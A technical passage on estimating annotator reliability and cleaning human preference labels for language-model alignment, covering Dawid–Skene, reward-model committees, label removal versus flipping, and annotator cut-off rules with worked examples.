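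## Estimating credibility from labels already collected

A developer can't add gold questions to a finished dataset, but its labels still give some evidence about which annotators were careful. If several people labelled the same items, those who usually agree with the others are probably more accurate. When each item has only one label, the developer has to compare that label with something else, such as the labels on similar items or a model's prediction.

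### Where majority vote fails

Majority vote is the simplest way to settle disagreements, but it counts every annotator equally, so it can choose the response that is less likely to be better. Suppose three annotators judge independently, are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and vote A, B and B respectively. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is better and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the vote, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of $0.144/(0.144+0.036) = 0.8$, even though the majority chose B.

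Over many pairs, a majority vote of these three people would be right 79% of the time. The developer would do better to ignore the two weaker annotators.

The best rule for combining independent votes weights each vote by $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the annotator's accuracy. An annotator with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six 60% annotators to outvote one 90% annotator. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts in favour of B. Using this rule requires each annotator's accuracy, which the developer of a finished dataset doesn't have.

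### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' accuracies from the labels alone. In their problem, several doctors had taken the same patients' histories, and there was no true record to check them against. Knowing either the true answers or the doctors' accuracies would have made it possible to estimate the other, so their method starts with a guess about one, uses it to estimate the other, and alternates between the two to improve both.

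Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, whose entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the annotator records label $k$ when the true label is $t$. The matrix is more informative than a single accuracy figure because an annotator may recognise one label better than another. For example, an annotator who labels anything doubtful "harmful" gives unreliable "harmful" labels but reliable "safe" ones.

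The method then runs as follows, with $\gamma_{it}$ as the current probability that item $i$ has true label $t$:

1. Start with a rough $\gamma$, for instance by assuming that the majority is right.
2. In the maximisation step, score every annotator against the current guesses. Here $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave item $i$, the sums for $C$ run over the items this annotator labelled, and $\pi_t$ is the estimated share of all $N$ items with true label $t$:

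$$C^{(j)}_{tk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_{i} \gamma_{it}}, \qquad \pi_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_{it}$$

3. In the expectation step, use Bayes' rule to recalculate the probable true labels, multiplying over everyone who labelled the item:

$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{s} \pi_s \prod_j C^{(j)}_{s,\,y_{ij}}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

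The results can differ sharply from a majority vote. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case where two of three annotators choose category 1, but the formula gives that category a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 1 is rare, at 20% of items. If the two categories were equally common, its probability would still be only 0.34, because the two annotators who chose it often do so by mistake.

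### One iteration by hand

Suppose three annotators label the same 200 preference pairs. Their labels on 100 of the pairs follow the patterns below, and their labels on the other 100 follow the same patterns with A and B swapped.

| Labels from annotators 1, 2, 3 | Pairs | Probability that A is better, at the start | After one iteration | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 45 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
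| A, A, B | 21 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A, B, A | 21 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A, B, B | 13 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The starting guess is that the majority is always right. Counting the swapped patterns, the majority chose A on 100 pairs. Annotator 1 chose A on 87 of those, and annotators 2 and 3 on 79 each. The figures for B are the same, so the maximisation step gives

$$C^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.87 & 0.13\\ 0.13 & 0.87\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{(2)} = C^{(3)} = \begin{pmatrix}0.79 & 0.21\\ 0.21 & 0.79\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \pi_A = \pi_B = 0.5$$

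For a pair labelled A, B, B, the expectation step gives A a weight of $0.5 \times 0.87 \times 0.21 \times 0.21 = 0.019$ and B a weight of $0.5 \times 0.13 \times 0.79 \times 0.79 = 0.041$. Normalizing these weights raises the probability of A from 0 to 0.32.

B is still ahead, but the next maximisation step gives annotators 2 and 3 less credit for having outvoted annotator 1. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and here A takes seven iterations to overtake B. The estimated accuracies eventually settle at 90%, 70% and 70%, the values used to make up the example.

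Both kinds of credibility can be read off the result. The credibility of a single label is the final $\gamma$ for the answer recorded, so annotator 1's lone A has a credibility of 0.62 and the two Bs opposing it have 0.38. For annotators, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, average the diagonal of the matrix:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} C^{(j)}_{tt}$$

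Here $K$ is the number of possible labels. Huang and colleagues apply the method to preference data with three labels (A, B and tie), and use the scores to weight each pair in fine-tuning. Because of the averaging, an annotator who always picks the better response but never records a tie can score at most 0.67.

### What the method needs

When labels are balanced and each annotator makes both kinds of mistake equally often, three annotators' accuracies follow directly from how often each two of them agree:

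$$(2q_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

In the example, annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 66% of pairs, and the others agree with each other on 58%. The right-hand side is $0.32 \times 0.32/0.16 = 0.64$, so $q_1$ is 0.9.

The formula needs three people whose labels overlap. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which countless combinations of accuracies could produce. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies Dawid–Skene to two labellers, both language models, but makes up for the missing information with 400 human-labelled items and a built-in assumption that the labellers are usually right. A larger project can have the same problem if it splits its annotators into teams that never label the same items, because the data can't show which team is better.

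The estimates also need a fair number of labels from each annotator. Someone who gets 80 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 72% to 88%, even when the right answers are known. With very few labels, an annotator's matrix can contain zeros, which would let a single unexpected label decide the outcome. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid this by adding a small fraction to every count.

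Most of the votes also have to be better than chance. The formula gives the square of $2q_1-1$, so accuracies of 10%, 30% and 30% would fit the example as well as 90%, 70% and 70%. Starting from the majority leads the method to the higher accuracies, which are correct unless most annotators are usually wrong. *HERO* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating generative models, proves that the procedure may not find the true accuracies without any gold labels, and starts from known answers instead. For a preference dataset, a modest set of items relabelled by experts would serve as those known answers.

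### Hard items

Dawid–Skene treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. For a two-way choice, it seems to unfairly penalise annotators who label many ambiguous pairs, although Huang and colleagues write that it does not, because it estimates accuracies and true labels together. When both responses have an equal estimated chance of being better, either label counts as half right, which pulls the annotator's score towards 0.5. An annotator who is 90% accurate on clear pairs would score about 0.7 if half of their pairs were ambiguous.

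A model known as GLAD adds a number for each item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the probability that annotator $j$ labels item $i$ correctly is

$$P(y_{ij} = t_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

where $t_i$ is the true label, $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when $\beta_i$ is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. A weaker annotator with an ability of 0.5 is right 62% and 51% of the time. A mistake on a hard item therefore says little about anyone. The drawback is that the method has to estimate a difficulty for every item, and three labels per pair are not much to go on.

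Neither model accounts for expertise in particular subjects. Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, point out that a single overall score can make a narrow expert look unreliable even if their labels in their own field are excellent. Their method trains one neural network to predict the correct label from the text and another to predict whether a given annotator will label it correctly. In tests on simulated and real annotators, it predicted correct labels and identified the worst annotators better than earlier methods. The method is appealing for chatbot feedback, which covers many subjects, but it needs enough labels to learn each annotator's strengths as well as their average reliability.

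### Shared mistakes and minority views

Shared mistakes make agreement look too high, and they also distort credibility scores. Suppose annotators 2 and 3 paste every pair into the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time, while annotator 1 reads the responses and is right 90% of the time. Annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other on every pair, and annotator 1 agrees with them on 66%. The formula gives annotators 2 and 3 a credibility of 1 and annotator 1 a credibility of 0.66, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove the only annotator who reads the responses.

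Honest annotators can share mistakes too. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in a text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot ones. Adding difficulty to the model does not solve this. A pair that most good annotators get wrong would need a negative $\beta_i$, and with two possible labels, that is mathematically identical to an ordinary pair whose correct answer is the other response. Only outside evidence, such as a gold question, can distinguish them.

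Annotators who hold a minority view can also get low scores, even if they make no mistakes. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer a chatbot that answers straight away and 20% prefer one that asks a follow-up question first. This difference decides 40% of the pairs, and everyone records their preferences without error. With enough labels per pair, the method takes the majority's choice as the truth. Annotators in the majority get a credibility of 1, and those in the minority get 0.6, the same as someone who guesses on four pairs out of five.

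Huang and colleagues say that their "true" preference is meant to combine differing opinions into a coherent signal, not to force one objectively correct answer. This reasonably describes the combined label, but the annotator scores are harder to defend this way because they still count every departure from the combined opinion as an error. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets that rate arguments, found three whose creators used similar measures to exclude annotators who were inconsistent with their colleagues.

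*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate spam from real differences between groups by estimating what each group thinks. Its simulations show that smaller groups need more labels per item. If a tenth of annotators hold the minority view and three people label each item, 73% of items have no label from the minority. With fifteen people per item, 21% still have none. Few preference datasets have nearly that many labels per pair.

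### Checking single labels against similar examples

Many datasets have only one label per item. The public version of Anthropic's HH data, for example, has one label per pair and does not identify the annotators. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compensates by treating the labels on similar texts as if they were extra labels on the same text.

They first convert each text into a list of numbers with a language model, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. They then assume that a text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, so that any difference between their recorded labels must be an error. If both labels are wrong equally often, the calculation is the one used earlier for two annotators: neighbours whose labels match 82% of the time imply a flip rate of 10%. The researchers count patterns among three neighbours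 instead of two, which lets them estimate a separate error rate for each label. They arrange these rates in a matrix $T$, much like a confusion matrix for the whole dataset, and define its credibility as

$$\Psi = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2K}}\,\lVert T - I\rVert_F$$

Here $I$ is the matrix for perfect labels, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences. For BeaverTails, a set of conversations marked safe or unsafe, the estimated error rates were 15.4% and 11.1%, which gives a credibility of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for labels chosen by coin toss.

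The method finds suspicious labels by comparing each one with the labels of neighbouring conversations. A "safe" label scores 0.24 if eight of the conversation's ten neighbours are marked unsafe, and 0.97 if eight are marked safe. The method then changes the lowest-scoring labels, using the estimated error rates to decide how many.

Across 11 datasets labeled for harmful language, the researchers found and changed an average of 6.16% of the labels, though people did not verify every change. The highest figure, 15.11% for Anthropic's harmlessness data, is due in large part to how they prepared the data. They split each preference pair and labeled the preferred conversation harmless and the other harmful, even when both were harmful. When they kept the pairs together, the method flagged only 5.4%. The second-highest figure, 12.36%, has a similar weakness, because they gave each part of a conversation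 the label of the whole. Without these two datasets, the average is 4.5%.

The error rates in the matrices are much higher than the share of labels changed. For toxic comments, $T$ implies that more than a quarter of labels are wrong, but the method changed only 4.8%. Zhu and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that the cleaning is cautious, but they could also mean that the neighbours are misleading. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" followed by a refusal is close in meaning to the same question followed by instructions. Wherever such neighbours have different true labels, the method counts the difference as a labelling error.

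To measure the benefit of cleaning, the researchers trained classifiers on the original and the cleaned labels.

| Model and task | Test labels | Score with original labels | Score with cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BeaverTails | Original for one, cleaned for the other | 88.4% | 92.1% |
| BERT, BeaverTails | Only those that cleaning left unchanged | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Llama 2, harmlessness pairs | Original for one, cleaned for the other | 63.7% | 70.3% |
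| Llama 2, harmlessness pairs | Only those that cleaning left unchanged | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| BERT, toxic comments | Disputed labels redone by people | 47.3 (F1) | 53.9 (F1) |

The larger gains come from testing each model on its own version of the labels, which favours cleaning because the cleaned test is easier. On labels shared by both versions, the gains shrink to half a point and two points. The last row is the most persuasive because people settled the disputed labels. However, half of that test consisted of comments the method had flagged, so ordinary comments would show a smaller benefit. The experiments also tested classifiers, and a better classifier of harmful text may not lead to a better chatbot.

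### A committee of reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the HH labels against eight reward models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard. Each model scored both responses in a pair, and the higher score either matched the human label or contradicted it. All eight models contradicted 7.1% of the labels, and at least five contradicted 25.8%. All eight scored the same response higher in only 44% of pairs.

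The researchers then asked three people to judge 160 of the pairs again, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". The more reward models opposed a label, the more likely the new annotators were to oppose it. Among the labels that the whole committee and most of the new annotators rejected, 64% were clear mistakes. In one, a user who already liked board games asked what else to do on a date, and the original annotator preferred the response that suggested board games. The other rejected labels involved subjective questions, differing standards, or two bad responses. This supports trusting a unanimous committee, but the 64% comes from no more than 40 pairs and is not the error rate for all the labels the committee unanimously rejected.

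Yeh and colleagues based a cleaning rule on these findings. They flipped the labels that all eight models contradicted, and removed harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three models supported, because both responses were bad in many of them. They kept everything else, including pairs where people seemed to differ in taste. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77 of 100 comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, with the same model trained on the original data. Counting ties as successes slightly overstates the improvement, but losing only 23 comparisons is still a good result.

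Estimates of how many HH labels are suspicious depend heavily on the method. *RLTHF* (2025) checks the human labels with a reward model trained on those same labels, while Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab.

| Check | Share of HH labels flagged |
|---|---|
| Similar examples, Zhu and colleagues (harmlessness pairs only) | 5.4% |
| All eight reward models contradict the label, Yeh and colleagues | 7.1% |
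| One reward model trained on the same labels, *RLTHF* | 25% |
| At least five of eight reward models contradict the label, Yeh and colleagues | 25.8% |
| Cleanlab, Pan and colleagues | 39% |

### Removing or flipping suspicious labels

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, one of which (UltraFeedback) was labeled by an AI model. After each kind of cleaning, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and scored its answers with a reward model not used for cleaning. Their committee had six members.

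| Treatment | HH | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee contradicts | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip those labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that the whole committee contradicts | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o contradicts | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

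Removing labels that most of the committee contradicted worked best on all four datasets, while flipping them made the model worse on three. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and requests to describe a product that the prompt gave no details about. Flipping the label on such a pair does not improve it. Some flagged labels were also correct, so flipping them added errors.

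On SafeRLHF, removing only the most suspicious labels roughly halved the score, but removing those and many more raised it by a third. Random variation between training runs may partly explain this discrepancy. The benefit of removing labels also varies with the training method. With CPO, an alternative to DPO, the same removal lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31, even though GPT-4o judged the model trained on the cleaned data to win or tie 70.5% of the time, so the two judges evidently used different criteria.

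Flipping has nonetheless helped in other experiments. *RLTHF* reports that DPO on its flipped labels improved the model more than DPO on the original labels, for both HH and TL;DR. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) looks more narrowly for labels that teach one particular bias. It estimates how much each training label pushes a reward model towards mistakes on a small trusted set of examples, such as pairs where the shorter answer is better. In a follow-up survey, people found that mislabelled pairs were more common among the 100 HH labels it ranked as most harmful.

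### The judge's own preferences

One objection is that a model used as a judge may remove labels because it disagrees with them rather than because they are wrong. This objection is correct for flipping. If a developer flips every label that the committee contradicts, every label in the dataset then matches the committee's choice, and the human annotators' choices have no effect on the final labels.

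Removal keeps only the labels on which people and the committee agree. Suppose both are right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The committee will contradict 25.5% of the labels, close to the share that Yeh and colleagues found, and exactly half of those labels will be right. Removing all the contradicted labels cuts the error rate from 15% to 3%, whereas flipping them leaves it at 15%. So removal can work well even when the committee is no more accurate than the people it is checking, but it discards a quarter of the data, including many correct labels.

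The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful here. Many reward models learned from human preferences, often including a bias towards long answers. If the annotators and the committee share this bias, cleaning keeps labels where the annotator wrongly chose the longer answer and discards some where the annotator correctly chose the shorter one. A larger committee doesn't help if its members have the same bias.

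The usual tests would not reveal this, because Yeh and colleagues and Yeh and Li both measure success with GPT-4o and another reward model, and these may share the committee's preferences. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's judgments with human ones on 50 comparisons and found high agreement, so the gains probably don't just reflect GPT-4o's particular preferences. But they acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they can't measure how many good labels the cleaning removed. Newer, more capable judges should make fewer factual mistakes, but greater capability does not bring their preferences closer to those of a chatbot's users. Kraus and Kroll argue that where users need to agree with a model's decisions, as in detecting toxic language, the training data should represent those users' preferences.

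One remedy is to give the judge more information about what people prefer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives its language-model judges nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight examples that people have already labelled. This should help when the judge misinterprets the criteria. It helps less with preferences that neither the guidelines nor the examples cover.

It is safer to use a judge to choose which labels people should recheck. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck a label when all the reward models disagree with it, which in a dataset like HH would mean about 7,000 rechecks per 100,000 pairs. The annotators should not see the committee's choice, or some will defer to it. A developer can also test directly for imposed preferences by counting how often the flagged labels favour the shorter response. If the figure is 70% among flagged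 labels and 45% among the rest, the committee may be filtering for length, and people should recheck a sample of the flagged pairs before anyone deletes them.

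## Setting a cut-off for annotators and labels

After scoring annotators or flagging suspicious labels, a developer still has to decide how bad a score must be before removing the data. The cut-off can apply to four things, and each kind of cut-off tends to remove some good data.

| What the cut-off applies to | Example of a rule | Good data it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's score | Drop everyone with an estimated accuracy below 0.65 | Labels from people with few labels or minority views |
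| Agreement about an item | Drop pairs on which three annotators don't all agree | Hard or divisive pairs |
| Stated confidence | Drop labels that the annotator marked as a guess | Correct labels from cautious people |
| A model's estimate that the label is right | Drop the 20% of labels with the lowest estimates | Labels that reflect preferences the model lacks |

The choice of cut-off depends partly on what the project recorded. An annotator cut-off requires a record of who gave each label, which the public HelpSteer2 data doesn't include. Stated confidence is available only if the project asked annotators for it, and Huang and colleagues got small, mixed gains from filtering on it in MultiPref. A model can score the labels in any dataset, even one with neither record.

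Cut-offs also don't carry over from one scoring method to another. An annotator accuracy of 0.7 is mediocre for a two-way choice. But MultiPref annotators average 0.646 on the three-label score that Huang and colleagues use, so a cut-off of 0.7 would probably remove most of them.

### Rules from published datasets

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets have unusually explicit cut-off rules. For *HelpSteer2*, at least three people rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The data contractor kept the three annotations that agreed most, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others or whom it considered "untrusted". The researchers then dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response differed by more than 2 points. They chose 2 points as a compromise between keeping data and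 reducing noise, since people can disagree as a matter of taste.

The final step removed about 10% of samples, but the project excluded about half of all annotations. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average. If that average includes everyone who rated them, dropping outliers and disputed samples accounts for only about a fifth of the annotations. Most of the exclusions must then have come from the contractor's checks on annotators and individual ratings.

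*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) applied a similar rule to direct comparisons. Three to five annotators chose a number from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), excluding zero. The researchers kept the three closest answers and dropped the 10% of tasks where these were more than 2 points apart. They then dropped another 22%, where the average of the three rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

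Together, those two steps keep a pair with three answers only if all three favour the same response. The scale has no zero, so answers on opposite sides can be within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such answers averages close enough to zero for the last step to remove it. However, the three answers may come from a group of five. Answers of −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2 become 1, 2 and 2, so a 3–2 split enters the training data as a unanimous preference.

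Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878 over these steps, which the researchers take as evidence of good reliability. But selecting for agreement inflates kappa here too. If three annotators picked their answers by rolling a die, the surviving pairs would have a kappa of 0.86. The share of pairs lost is more informative, because these steps would remove 75% of the pairs if the answers were random, and they removed about 30% with the real annotators.

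In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same rule for a larger dataset of 40,476 samples. They publish the pairs that round to zero but don't train reward models on them. They also remove a sample if even one annotator says that neither response is valid. This rule wrongly removes more samples as more people label each one. If each annotator makes this judgment in error 2% of the time, three annotators wrongly remove about 6% of samples and five remove about 10%.

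*Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) applies both annotator and item cut-offs to a dataset of image ratings. Each person did 50 tasks, including five with obvious answers. The researchers removed people who failed the obvious tasks, gave the same answer on more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority on more than 60%. This cut the data from 1,149,144 annotations to 480,412. They then discarded questionnaires with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.4 or less, which left 431,800.

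The 60% limit on disagreement is lenient, even though the first stage removed 58% of the annotations. Someone who picks at random among three options will disagree with the majority about two-thirds of the time, so over 50 tasks the limit would catch only about four in five such people.

### When a smaller dataset is better

Random flips multiply the number of labels needed to settle a close comparison by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The same factor gives a rough value for a dataset. If $N$ labels on close pairs have an average accuracy of $q$, they carry about as much useful signal as

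$$N(2q-1)^2$$

perfect labels. Removing weak annotators raises $q$ and lowers $N$, so the signal can go either way.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, of which 70% come from annotators who are 85% accurate. The other 30% come from a weaker group.

| Accuracy of the weaker group | Average accuracy of all labels | Signal from all 10,000 labels | Signal from the better 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
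| 0.55 | 0.76 | 2,704 | 3,430 |
| 0.66 | 0.793 | 3,434 | 3,430 |
| 0.70 | 0.805 | 3,721 | 3,430 |

Dropping the weaker group helps if its members are less than about 66% accurate. The gain is clear when they are barely better than chance, but dropping them is a loss if they are 70% accurate.

Removing one annotator from a large pool raises the signal if that annotator's $2q-1$ is less than half the pool's average $2q-1$. With an average accuracy of 0.8, the cut-off is an accuracy of 0.65, and with an average of 0.7 it is 0.60. A developer with a less accurate pool should therefore tolerate weaker annotators. Removing the least accurate annotators raises the average, so the developer has to recalculate it after each removal.

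The formula assumes that training weights every remaining label equally and that errors are random, so it understates the harm from errors with a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers. It also measures evidence on close pairs, where labels are scarce relative to what the model needs to learn. If a dataset already has plenty of labels, losing some does less harm than the formula suggests.

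### Finding careless users with two unequal models

Developers can also collect comparisons from users, for example by occasionally showing a ChatGPT user two answers and asking which is better. Users know what they wanted from their questions. But nobody pays them to be careful, and developers can't easily insert gold questions or repeated items into their conversations.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two responses with different models, A and B, where A is known to be better. A careful user should choose A's response more often than B's, while someone clicking at random will choose each half the time. As in the model of gold questions described earlier, user $j$ has an attentiveness $\eta_j$ between 0 and 1, the probability of treating a pair carefully instead of tossing a coin. If careful people prefer A's response on a share $\mu$ of prompts, then

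$$P(\text{user } j \text{ chooses A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

With a $\mu$ of 0.8, a fully attentive user chooses A 80% of the time, and one who is attentive half the time chooses it 65% of the time.

The company doesn't know how attentiveness varies among its users, so it estimates this with the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid–Skene:

1. Start with a guess, such as 80% careful users and 20% casual ones.
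2. Use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each level of attentiveness is for each user. For someone who chose A $k$ times out of $n$, with $a_\eta$ as the probability of choosing A from the formula above,

$$P(\eta \mid k, n) \propto P(\eta)\; a_\eta^{\,k}\,(1-a_\eta)^{\,n-k}$$

3. Refit the overall distribution $P(\eta)$ to these individual estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the distribution stops changing.

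The company then sets a required attentiveness $\eta^*$ and keeps a user only if

$$P(\eta_j \ge \eta^* \mid \text{labels}) \ge 0.95$$

Cai and Li let the developer choose $\eta^*$ because it depends on what the data is for. They suggest estimating $\mu$ by having experts label a few dozen pairs.

The procedure doesn't use the prompts or responses. If all users have the same number of labels and the same $\mu$, ranking them by estimated attentiveness is identical to ranking them by how often they chose model A. The method therefore takes little compute, but it can misclassify an unusual user as careless. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.8 in general, but one careful user mostly asks about a subject where the two models are nearly equal, with a $\mu$ of 0.6. That user will appear to pay attention only a third of the time. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by subject or using a reward model to estimate $\mu$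 for each person.

To test the filter, the researchers simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. A simulated user chose the response that a reward model called Skywork scored higher when attentive, and picked one at random otherwise. The researchers ranked the users and kept the top 80% instead of applying the 95% rule. They then trained models with DPO and measured how often these beat the original model, again according to Skywork.

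| Model and source of prompts | Win rate with all users / top 80%, when 80% of users are careful and 20% casual | Win rate with all users / top 80%, when attentiveness varies around an average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, UltraFeedback | 63% / 67% | 58% / 64% |
| Qwen 7B, HelpSteer3 | 67% / 73% | 67% / 68% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 52% / 56% | 51% / 52% |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer3 | 58% / 66% | 56% / 60% |

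Filtering helped in all eight cases, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. When 20% of users were casual, the cut-off exactly matched the true share of careful users, a share a real company wouldn't know. Using the same reward model as both user and judge also makes the task easier than it would be with people, whose preferences differ from each other and from Skywork's scores.

Filtering raised the win rate only when one of the two response-writing models was better than the other. With equal models, the win rate stayed at 59% after filtering, although removing users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. Filtering raised the win rate from 60% to 64% with a $\mu$ of 0.74, and from 58% to 64% with a $\mu$ of 0.98. A company using the method therefore has to show users some responses from a noticeably weaker model.

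The best cut-off became stricter as careless users became more common. When average attentiveness was 0.75, keeping 80% of users worked best, and when it was 0.5, removing more users worked better. The signal formula also removes more users when more are careless, but even with perfect knowledge of attentiveness, it would remove only about 1% of the first population and 8% of the second. Stricter cut-offs probably worked better in the simulation because it had around 20,000 labels, mostly on pairs with an obvious winner, so losing some did little harm.

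### Uncertain scores

The 95% rule can do harm when users have few labels. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.74, 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98, and the rest have an attentiveness of 0.2. A user with 50 labels must then choose model A at least 35 times to pass. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one, which keeps anyone who is more likely to be careful than casual. The last column applies the signal formula to 100 users, counting a fully attentive user as 1.

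| Rule | Careful users kept | Casual users kept | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100% | 100% | 68 |
| Keep if more likely careful than casual | 97% | 19% | 73 |
| Keep if at least 95% likely to be careful | 77% | 2% | 59 |
| Keep careful users only, with perfect knowledge | 100% | 0% | 77 |

By this measure, the 95% rule is worse than no filter, because it removes nearly a quarter of the careful users to catch a few more casual ones. It also excludes anyone who labels rarely, and a user with five labels fails even if they chose model A every time.

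Paid annotators with few labels have the same problem. A few of MultiPref's 227 annotators have reliability scores below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that most of these annotators had labelled very few items, so their scores were unstable. A cut-off would have removed them for being new or occasional workers.

One solution is to pull each score towards the average, and to do so more strongly for people with few labels. If an annotator is right on $k$ of $n$ checked labels, the adjusted accuracy is

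$$\hat q = \frac{k + m\,q_0}{n+m}$$

where $q_0$ is the average accuracy of all annotators and $m$ is how many labels' worth of trust that average deserves. Take a $q_0$ of 0.8 and an $m$ of 20. Someone with 3 right out of 6 gets 0.73, while someone with 100 right out of 200 gets 0.53. With a cut-off of 0.66, the newcomer stays and the experienced guesser goes, although both were right half the time.

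Even adjusted scores depend partly on luck, so the annotators just above a cut-off include some who did better than usual on the items used to score them. A developer who wants to know how accurate the remaining annotators are should check some of their labels that were not used in the scoring.

### Cut-offs tuned on the test set

Yeh and Li tested a cut-off based on models' estimates of whether each label is right. They trained eight reward models on each dataset and, for each pair, averaged the models' reward gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. They then removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest average gaps and trained a model on the rest. The table gives the average reward for each resulting model's answers.

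| Share removed | HH | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

In their main comparison of cleaning methods, Yeh and Li reported this method at the share that gave the best final result on each dataset. On SafeRLHF the best share was 20%, which scored 0.16 higher than no cleaning. But the four shares averaged 0.26 lower than no cleaning, so a developer who picked one without seeing the results would more likely have made the model worse.

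Choosing the cut-off with the best result favours cut-offs that scored well by chance. Yeh and Li measured win rates on 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If four cut-offs were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-looking one would appear 3.6 points better than it is, on average. Testing all four on the same prompts reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Cai and Li likewise found their best cut-offs by comparing win rates on the test prompts.

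Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20–30% of the data works best, and note that this range matches estimates of the noise in HH. The table only weakly supports this conclusion. On HelpSteer2, removing 20% instead of 10% raised the score by 0.88, and on HH the score fell, rose and fell again as more data was removed. Much of this is probably random variation between training runs.

### Losing hard items

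A cut-off on agreement removes a larger share of hard pairs than of easy ones. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and each annotator labels 95% of the easy pairs and 65% of the hard ones correctly. Three independent annotators will all agree on 86% of the easy pairs but only 32% of the hard ones. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, the share of hard pairs falls from 50% to 27%. The remaining hard pairs have more accurate labels than a majority vote would give across all the hard pairs, but the model trains on far fewer of the comparisons it has most to learn from.

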